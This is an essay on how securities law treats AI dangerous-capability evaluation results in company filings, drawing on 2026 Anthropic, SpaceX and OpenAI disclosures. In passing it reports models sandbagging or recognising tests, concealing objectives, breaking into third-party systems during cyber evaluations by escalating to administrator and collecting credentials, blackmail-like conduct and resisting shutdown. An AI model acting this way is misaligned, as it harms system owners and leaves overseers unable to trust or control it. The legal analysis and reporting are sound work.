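# Securities liability for dangerous capability evaluation results in company filings

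## Evaluation results and the filings they could enter

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before they release a model. They publish most of the results in a system card, a technical report released with the model.

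Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the US public must describe its business and risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. It can owe damages or penalties if those filings mislead investors. How this law treats evaluation results mattered little until 2026, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private and the developers with listed shares earned most of their money from other products. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

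### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation result consists of a set of tasks, an elicitation method, a score, a capability threshold, and a judgment about whether the model has crossed that threshold. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

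Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words rather than numbers. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new kinds.

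Neither definition contains a number, but Anthropic sets numerical "benchmarks of notable capability" for individual tests. Mythos 5.1 beat most of these benchmarks.

| Test | What the model had to do | Benchmark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | Plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
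| DNA screening evasion | Design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' checks | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| RNA modeling and design | Predict how sequences perform and design better ones | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above it on both measures |
| Virus shell prediction | Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | A standard protein model's accuracy | Above it |

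The first three tests bear on CB-1. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" that threshold and applies safeguards as though it does. The last two tests bear on CB-2. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach that threshold, even though it beat the benchmark on both tests, and based this conclusion mainly on human assessments. Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, one chemist gave a 0, and nobody gave a 4. Testers also found that the model rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

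So a reader who has every score still cannot work out the judgment from them. Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that it falls short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Despite this large jump, the judgment did not change. The gap between score and judgment matters legally because a score is a fact that someone can check, while "does not cross the threshold" is closer to an opinion.

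### Why the judgment is uncertain

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. On the RNA task, each model first had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Anthropic then gave the models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

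The software around a model can affect its score even more. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and 99% when the testers connected it through a different adapter. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but the effect does not appear specific to that test. Smaller changes can also alter which of two models scores higher. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 went from trailing Claude Opus 5 (0.56 versus 0.59) to leading it (0.59 versus 0.55). Anthropic is probably right that these differences are not meaningful, in which case a gap of a few points between two models on this test means little.

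A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test made of them, so Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused. Anthropic based its CB-2 decision on weaknesses its experts found, which it suspects were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

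Tests can also be too easy to find the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in the spring, but would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. In its alignment audits, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do, Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it believes it is being tested and acts on that belief. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, noted that such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures do not carry over to biology tests, but the concern still applies because a model that can spot a test could also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in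 internal use found no case of sandbagging. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changes behaviour, in either direction, and without such an estimate nobody can correct the results for it.

Developers sometimes report only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level without qualification. In other cases the uncertainty is never resolved. OpenAI treated an older product, ChatGPT agent, as having High biological capability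 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. An investor who learns only that a developer "treats" a model as dangerous cannot tell whether the tests found a danger or failed to rule one out.

### System cards and SEC filings

No SEC rule prescribes what a system card contains, and a developer can revise a card after publication. OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September and a new appendix a week later. Developers also withhold information. Anthropic bases part of its judgment about automated AI research on internal measures that it redacted from its public risk report.

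Publication can also lag behind knowledge. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. The finding on automation was not alarming, since METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and for nearly seven weeks investors could not read an outside finding about its model.

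An SEC filing is more rigid. SEC rules set its headings, company officers sign most of the main forms, and the text stays in a public database. A company can change a filing by submitting an amendment, but the original remains available for comparison. Four forms are relevant to evaluation results.

| Form | When a company files it | Where an evaluation result could appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-1 | Before it first sells shares to the public | Risk factors; description of the business |
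| 10-K | Once a year | The same headings, and management's discussion of the company's finances |
| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | Changes to the risk factors; management's discussion |
| 8-K | Usually within four business days of an event on the SEC's list, or voluntarily | A voluntary announcement or an attached document |

The S-1 is a registration statement that contains the prospectus, the document buyers receive. The company cannot complete the sale until the registration statement takes effect, usually when the SEC declares it effective. The SEC does not endorse the contents by doing so. The main legal claim over a registration statement depends on whether the text was accurate on the date it took effect.

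An 8-K covers events such as a major acquisition, the departure of a chief executive or a material cybersecurity incident. The SEC's list of these events doesn't include capability test results. A developer announcing one on an 8-K would have to use one of the form's two open-ended headings, and the choice affects whether the result is "filed" or "furnished".

Companies give both filed and furnished reports to the SEC, and anyone can read them. Filing a report exposes the company to Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets investors sue over a false statement in the report if they relied on it. Filed text can also become part of a registration statement that refers to it. Large established companies often keep a registration statement open so that they can sell securities quickly, and it may include later filings automatically. Section 18 does not apply to a furnished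 report, and the report's text stays out of registration statements unless the company chooses to include it.

The 10-K is filed, and so is the 10-Q apart from its financial information, which is exempt from Section 18. Whether information in an 8-K is filed or furnished depends on the heading it appears under. Information under Item 7.01, which companies use to give the whole market news at once, is furnished, while information under Item 8.01, "Other Events", is filed. A developer could therefore attach the same system card under either heading, but its liability would differ. A card posted only on the developer's website is neither filed nor furnished, but the general rule against securities fraud still covers it.

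### Which developers are public companies

Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have traded publicly for many years and file annual, quarterly and current reports. SpaceX joined them in June 2026 with an offering that raised $85 billion (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November, and the company priced its offering the same day at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses both discuss the risks of the companies' AI models.

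OpenAI is still private. It announced on 8 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of an S-1, which ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) described as preliminary paperwork. The company made the announcement because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). SEC staff comment on such a draft before the public sees it, and it creates no registration statement liability unless a final version takes effect. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" this would be an ill-advised moment. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expects to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Securities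 law applies to OpenAI even while it is private, because the fraud rule also covers private sales of shares.

### The main liability rules, and an invented example

Most of the rules apply only to errors that are material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Besides Section 18, these are the ones that matter most:

- Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material errors in its registration statement, without proof of intent or negligence.
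- Section 12(a)(2) of the same act lets buyers recover from a seller who used a misleading prospectus and cannot show reasonable care.
- Section 17(a), also in the 1933 act, lets the SEC act against misleading sales of securities, in some cases on proof of negligence alone.
- Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, covers public statements made anywhere, but private plaintiffs must prove scienter, which is intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness.
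- SEC rules require a public company to have disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what goes into its filings.

A safe harbor that Congress enacted in 1995 works in the other direction and protects some projections and plans from private suits.

An example makes these rules easier to compare. Model M and its developer are invented. The developer tests Model M on a biology task and has set a threshold of 70%. With standard prompting the model scores 62%. A second run, with better elicitation, gives 74%. (A real threshold would probably be verbal, like CB-2, which would leave more room for argument about whether the model had crossed it.)

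Both scores are accurate. Suppose the developer tells investors only about the 62%. If the second run came before its registration statement took effect, the statement omitted an existing, contrary result. If the second run came a month later, the 62% was the best evidence available at the time, and the dispute is over whether the developer must update its disclosure.

The outcome of a Rule 10b-5 case can also depend on who knew about the 74% result when the company filed. The chief executive may have seen it before signing the filing, or only the testing team may have, or only an outside evaluator who had not yet told the company. These differences do not affect the company's own liability under Section 11.

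## When a result must be disclosed, and what Anthropic and SpaceX disclosed

US law does not require a company to publish every fact investors would like. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." Suppose the developer of Model M goes public and does not tell investors about either of the model's biology scores, 62% and 74%. An investor who sues must first identify a rule that required the developer to disclose them.

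### Rules that create a duty to disclose

The SEC's Regulation S-K sets most of the requirements for a filing's contents, apart from the financial statements. *The LLM Public Offering* (WJLTA, 2026) explains that Item 105, which governs the "Risk Factors" section, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make investing in it speculative or risky and to explain concisely how each one affects the company. The SEC discourages risks so generic that any company could list them. Under Item 105, a test result is relevant only as evidence of a risk. A developer could probably comply without disclosing any scores by stating that its models may help people build weapons and that this could lead to regulation or lawsuits.

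Item 303, which governs management's discussion of the company's finances, covers more of what the company knows. It requires the company to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or income. Under SEC guidance from 1989, management asks whether the uncertain event is reasonably likely to happen. If management can determine that it is not, no disclosure is necessary. Otherwise, management must assume the event will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote".

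This procedure suits evaluation results because developers often report that they cannot rule something out. Suppose Model M's developer holds back any model that scores above 70%, knows that Model M scored 74%, and expects it to bring in a fifth of next year's revenue. If management cannot say that a delay is not reasonably likely, it has to assume the delay and work out the cost, and a fifth of a year's revenue is plainly material. The filing would then have to discuss the delay, though not necessarily the score. The developer's best answer would be that it can add safeguards and still release on time, in which case the test result has no material effect on revenue and Item 303 does not apply.

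Rule 408, which covers registration statements, and Rule 12b-20, which covers periodic and current reports, also require the company to add any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. If the prospectus reports the 62%, Rule 408 requires it to include the 74% as well, but the rule does not require the 74% if nothing in the prospectus would be misleading without it.

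The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out that some parts of Regulation S-K require disclosure whether or not the information is material. None of those parts covers AI evaluations, so whether a developer must disclose a result depends almost entirely on whether the result is material.

### Silence after *Macquarie*

Investors cannot always sue when a company breaks one of these rules. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil and other liquids. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a cap on sulfur in shipping fuel that would take effect in 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it in its filings. In February 2018 the company announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for high-sulfur fuel oil had shrunk, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab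 Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b) and argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the problem.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements and half-truths. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

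The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which expressly covers a registration statement that omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". The consequences of omitting a fact therefore depend on the document it is left out of.

| What the developer did about the 74% | In the S-1 | In a later 10-K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left it out entirely, although Item 303 required a disclosure | Investors can sue under Section 11 | Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b); the SEC can still act |
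| Reported the 62% alone | Investors can sue under Section 11, and under Rule 10b-5(b) if they prove scienter | Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) if they prove scienter |

The table assumes that the 74% is material. It also leaves out the case where a 10-K becomes part of a later registration statement, which makes Section 11 apply again. And the Court did not decide whether silence could support a claim under the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes. Still, silence is most dangerous in the S-1. In the annual and quarterly reports that follow, a listed developer has a fairly clear incentive to omit scores, because disclosing one exposes it to more private litigation than disclosing none.

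The SEC spent 2026 reconsidering Regulation S-K. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the public for comments by 13 April. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he said the goal was to elicit material information without compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Atkins and Director Moloney of the SEC's staff criticised risk factors in February as excessively long and defensive, and suggested, among other remedies, a standard set of baseline risks. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes two rules the SEC proposed in May, one on registered offerings and one that would match reporting duties to a company's size and maturity.

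A proposal isn't binding until the SEC adopts it. Of these ideas, the baseline risks would matter most for evaluation results. If a standard list covered the generic risks, a developer's own section might shrink to the risks specific to its models. But the list might also include a stock paragraph on AI misuse, which developers could rely on instead of describing their own models' risks.

### When a result is material

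The basic test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should have learned before voting on a merger. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

The "total mix" includes what the public already knows, so if a developer has published a score in a system card, leaving it out of the prospectus may alter the mix very little. The developer has no such defence for a score it never published, like Model M's 74%, or for an outside finding that it has read and investors have not. The defence can fail even for published scores, because courts look at whether information really reached the market, and most buyers of shares are unlikely to read a long technical report written for AI researchers.

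Evaluation results matter to investors mostly because of what might follow from them, and *Basic* supplies the test for whether uncertain events are material. The company in that case denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was doing so. The Court held that materiality depends on balancing the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude for the company, so an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be very large.

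*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) addressed whether weak evidence of harm can be material. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Three medical professionals and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to show a statistically significant link. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. It added that the existence of such reports is not enough by itself to make them material, and that their source, content and context matter.

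A developer with only a handful of expert ratings, or two runs of one task, cannot justify silence just by saying it has too little data for a significance test. Silence would be especially hard to justify if the developer had acted on the evidence, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive proof. But a single alarming transcript among thousands of harmless ones is not automatically material.

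#### A calculation

Take a developer with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. This is about Anthropic's size: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. An internal test result implies a 10% chance that the developer will have to withdraw or restrict a model, at a cost of 30% of one quarter's revenue. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 0.30 × $17 billion = $510 million, or 3% of the quarter's revenue

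Accountants have long used 5% as a rule of thumb for materiality, and 3% falls below it. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued in 1999, SEC staff rejected relying only on any such number. They accept a percentage as a first step, but a smaller amount can still be material if, for example, it turns a profit into a loss, hides a change in a trend or affects compliance with regulation. The bulletin is about errors in accounts, but courts have applied its approach to other disclosures.

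The example shows why the staff took this view. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter at 11%, which on $17 billion would be a profit of about $1.9 billion. If revenue fell 30%, or $5.1 billion, and costs stayed the same, the developer would lose about $3.2 billion. In practice costs would fall somewhat, but perhaps not by much, since some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The 3% is also an average of two outcomes, no loss and a very large one, so the investor will never experience a 3% loss.

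A cautious lawyer might not want to defend the 10% figure in court, and the answer depends largely on that number. At 2%, the expected loss is $102 million, or 0.6% of revenue. At 25%, it is about $1.3 billion, or 7.5%. No biology test measures the chance that a government will act on its result, so the developer has to estimate it, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that an honest estimate was wrong.

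The calculation also counts only money that the company would lose, which is roughly how business groups understand the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the SEC that materiality has traditionally centred on a company's financial and operating performance. Those who want more disclosure about AI can start from the same premise. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) stress in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that AI already contributes substantially to corporate performance and risk. On this understanding, a result that alarms biologists is material only if it could also cost the company money.

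### How results could reach revenue: two events in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June, eleven days before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order. Meanwhile, the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

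Nineteen days is about a fifth of a quarter. If the two models had brought in half of Anthropic's revenue (a guess, for scale only) and no customer had switched to an older model, the company would have lost roughly a tenth of that quarter's sales. The lasting damage looks small. According to Mowshowitz, revenue still grew 45% over the next three months, and he attributes the slowdown from earlier growth mainly to rivals' better models.

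It is harder to say how far capability findings caused the order. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually because of what the recipient could do with it, so a model's abilities are a natural reason to impose them. But the administration was also in an open dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and another developer with identical test scores might not have received the same order. For the *Basic* test, the probability of a costly event therefore depends on the company's relations with the administration as well as on its evaluations.

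OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra involved no regulator. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026) reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Alignment tests are not dangerous capability evaluations in the strict sense, but their results affect revenue in the same way and more directly. The model failed a standard OpenAI had set, and a product due within weeks was not released. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

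OpenAI had no quarterly report to file, but the timing would be awkward for a listed developer. Suppose its model fails such a test on 5 October. Because Form 8-K has no item for test results, the company could wait until November, when its 10-Q for the September quarter is due. Even then, it would have to discuss any delay the failure caused only if that delay was reasonably likely to have a material effect. If the company were completing its first share sale on 6 October, it could not wait, because Section 11 would measure the registration statement against the facts on that day.

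### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its first offering. This may be partly because the 1995 safe harbor excludes first offerings, so a company going public has to protect itself with warnings.

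The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of what investors are buying. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A bad test result probably matters more to Anthropic's investors than to investors in a company that doesn't describe itself this way. Anthropic also courts business customers by emphasising safety, as Ortutay notes, so a safety failure could reduce its sales.

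Anthropic told investors that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company had raised this concern. It also warned of systems that take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence closest to an evaluation result, in which Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models.

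That is a statement of present fact, and if anything it is firmer than the system card, where Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the lower threshold for such weapons. But it is much less informative than the card. Neither Mills nor Ortutay quotes an evaluation score from the S-1, or a finding that a named model has or has not crossed a named threshold. Press coverage is a weak guide to the full contents of a 335-page document, but a score among such warnings would have been news. An investor cannot tell from the weapons sentence alone how close the next model is to the higher threshold, which would help in estimating the chance of a delayed release or a costly new safeguard.

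Leaving scores out was probably lawful under the rules above. Item 105 requires companies to describe risks, and Anthropic described this one. The scores for released models were public in the system cards. A plaintiff would have a stronger case over a result that Anthropic had not published, but would still have to show that the result was material.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about the limits of its tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude models also write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour there could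 undermine the research itself. Elsewhere, Anthropic said AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". These warnings qualify every score the company publishes, so they may be more useful to an investor than any single score.

The S-1 also discloses past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Mills describes. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that its own and other AI models have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. It acknowledged that people have already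 bypassed its safeguards and may do so again.

The break-ins are unusual because the evaluation itself caused the harm. The owners of the affected systems could bring claims, so the break-ins fit more easily into a conventional risk factor than a virology test score does.

Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, can cover. This is relevant to magnitude under the *Basic* test because an uninsured loss would fall on the company and its shareholders, up to the value of everything the company owns.

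#### Critics and defenders

Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, because it wants to sound like a normal company. By contrast, Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Under the *Basic* test, even the 10% figure makes the risk material on any view, because the loss would be total.

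Yet a shareholder could do little with such a claim. Amodei gave the estimate in public, so it is already in the total mix of information, and nobody would be left to collect damages if it came true. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* satirised the same difficulty before the filing, with a mock risk factor offering investors no guarantee against the collapse of civilisation.

Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) makes a related criticism, that materiality rules rest on the assumption that the worst outcome is a financial one. Both are right about the law, but they are criticizing securities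 regulation more than Anthropic. A prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, and a company that filled it with risks to third parties would be going beyond what Item 105 requires.

Others were more favourable. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this level of transparency is one of the strengths of US capital markets. Mills called the filing "unusually candid". But length can make candid disclosures harder to find. Mowshowitz found most of the text repetitious boilerplate, with important passages scattered through it. The SEC's leaders had made a similar complaint in February.

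### SpaceX's treatment of Grok

SpaceX is best known for rocket launches and satellite internet, but by 2026 a large part of its investors' money was going into AI. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, shows an operating loss of $6.4 billion in the AI segment for 2025. The segment took $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year. An evaluation result that threatened Grok, xAI's chatbot, could therefore matter to SpaceX's shareholders.

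SpaceX's risk factor on AI regulation is mostly about content. It described two of Grok's less restricted features, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and acknowledged that they carry heightened risks of explicit material, misinformation and nonconsensual imagery. SpaceX reported investigations in the United States and abroad, as well as proposed class actions, over allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. The Irish data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February 2026. SpaceX also disclosed that it had lost access to certain markets in the past, which is a third way that what a model can produce may affect revenue.

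These are concrete facts about legal trouble, some with dollar amounts. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links the images to a reserve of more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. The reserve is about the size of the expected loss in the example above and more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue for the first quarter of 2026.

The same risk factor contains very little about testing. In it, SpaceX mentioned that the Federal Trade Commission is asking developers how they have evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, but did not include what its own evaluations had found. SpaceX also did not discuss help with biological weapons or cyberattacks in the passage, and it described California's and New York's frontier AI laws as possible sources of cost and delay.

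SpaceX also opened its risk factors with a general disclaimer. References to past events are "by way of example only", it wrote, and are no representation about whether a given risk has or has not already occurred. Anthropic's account of its break-ins is much more useful to a reader, because it states that they happened. (Whether a company can safely describe something as a possibility when it has already occurred is a matter of half-truths.)

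MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* called the disclosures about Grok's legal and regulatory risks "unvarnished", which seems fair for the lawsuits and investigations. The main criticism has been of what SpaceX left out. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder advocacy organisation, complained to the SEC that the filing did not mention Elon Musk's March post that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", after departures had unsettled its staff. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group also wanted to know whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, an accounting check for a significant loss of value. SpaceX could answer that Musk's post was public and so already part of the "total mix" of information available to investors. It would be harder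 to use that defence for omitting an internal judgment about what xAI's assets were worth.

Safety advocates raised a different omission. Encode AI, an AI policy group, has published an account of a letter about xAI's safety record that cites *The Washington Post*'s reporting that only "two or three" people were working on safety there as of January. One critic quoted in the account considers xAI's number of safety incidents far out of proportion to its market share. If the staffing figure is right, an investor may learn more from it than from a test score. A team of three can run only a limited number of evaluations, and securities law requires a company to disclose certain facts it knows but does not require it to run the tests that would produce them.

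## How an accurate score can still mislead investors

Once a developer reports a score, it must also disclose whatever an investor needs to interpret the score correctly. Otherwise the report is a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. *Macquarie* bars some private suits over silence, but not suits over half-truths. The most useful precedents are cases involving drug companies, whose share prices also depend on tests whose results can vary with their design.

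### Two drug companies, two outcomes

In 2007 Arena Pharmaceuticals learned that rats taking its weight-loss drug, lorcaserin, were developing tumors. Arena told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which let the human trials continue but asked for follow-up tests and bi-monthly updates. Arena's chief executive later called this request "highly unusual". Arena thought the tumors came from a hormone effect that did not apply to people.

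Arena did not tell investors about the rat results. In March 2009 its chief executive told them he was confident of approval, partly because of "all the animal studies that have been completed". A filing in May cited long-term cancer studies in animals as evidence that the drug was safe. When the FDA revealed the rat results in September 2010, Arena's shares fell 40% in a day.

In *Carl Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2016), better known as *Schueneman v. Arena*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the investors' suit proceed. The court accepted that Arena might have had no duty to disclose the study if the company had not mentioned animal studies. Arena could have kept quiet about the dispute with the FDA or discussed it openly, but it could not tell investors that all its data was favorable.

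The court did not need to decide whether lorcaserin caused cancer in people. The FDA approved the drug in 2012, after independent pathologists found that Arena had overreported the tumors in the rats. It asked for the drug's withdrawal in 2020, after a large trial found more cancers among people taking it. Neither event changes the legal analysis, because investors in 2009 were trying to judge whether and when the FDA would approve the drug, and the rat study was clearly relevant to that.

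Sanofi won a case that looks similar at first. In 2011 it acquired Genzyme and its experimental multiple sclerosis drug, Lemtrada. Patients in the Lemtrada trials knew which drug they were taking, because Lemtrada is given in only two courses, a year apart, while the usual drugs are taken daily or weekly. From 2002 onward, the FDA told the drug's successive owners that running the trials unblinded could bias the results. In 2011 it called the lack of blinding "a major concern".

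The offering documents for the acquisition did not mention these warnings and put the chance of the FDA approving Lemtrada by March 2014 at 90%. Genzyme's shareholders received securities that would pay out if approval came by then. The price of these securities fell 62% in November 2013, when the FDA published its reviewers' doubts about the drug. The FDA rejected Lemtrada in December and approved it eleven months later, too late for the payout.

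In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims. The case differs from *Arena* mainly in what the companies claimed. Arena gave an untrue description of its evidence, while Sanofi and Genzyme gave optimistic opinions, which the FDA's warnings did not contradict. The FDA had also said that it might accept the trial design if the drug's effect was extremely large, and nobody disputed that the effect was large.

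Investors in Sanofi's securities also knew more than Arena's investors did. Genzyme had disclosed that its trials were not double-blind, and the FDA had published its preference for double-blind trials in 1998. The Second Circuit reasoned that sophisticated buyers of such a complex security would expect a company and the FDA to disagree during a drug's review. The investors' lawyer conceded that they had not alleged the FDA's feedback was out of the ordinary, whereas Arena's chief executive had described the FDA's request that way.

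The comparison is imperfect because the appeal in *Arena* was only about whether the investors had adequately alleged scienter, and the court called it a close case. Still, the two rulings suggest that a developer takes more risk when it describes its test evidence as uniformly good than when it gives an optimistic opinion about a model.

### Which omitted conditions matter

A prospectus could not list every condition that affects a capability score. Omitting a condition is a problem only if knowing it would change how a reasonable investor interprets the score.

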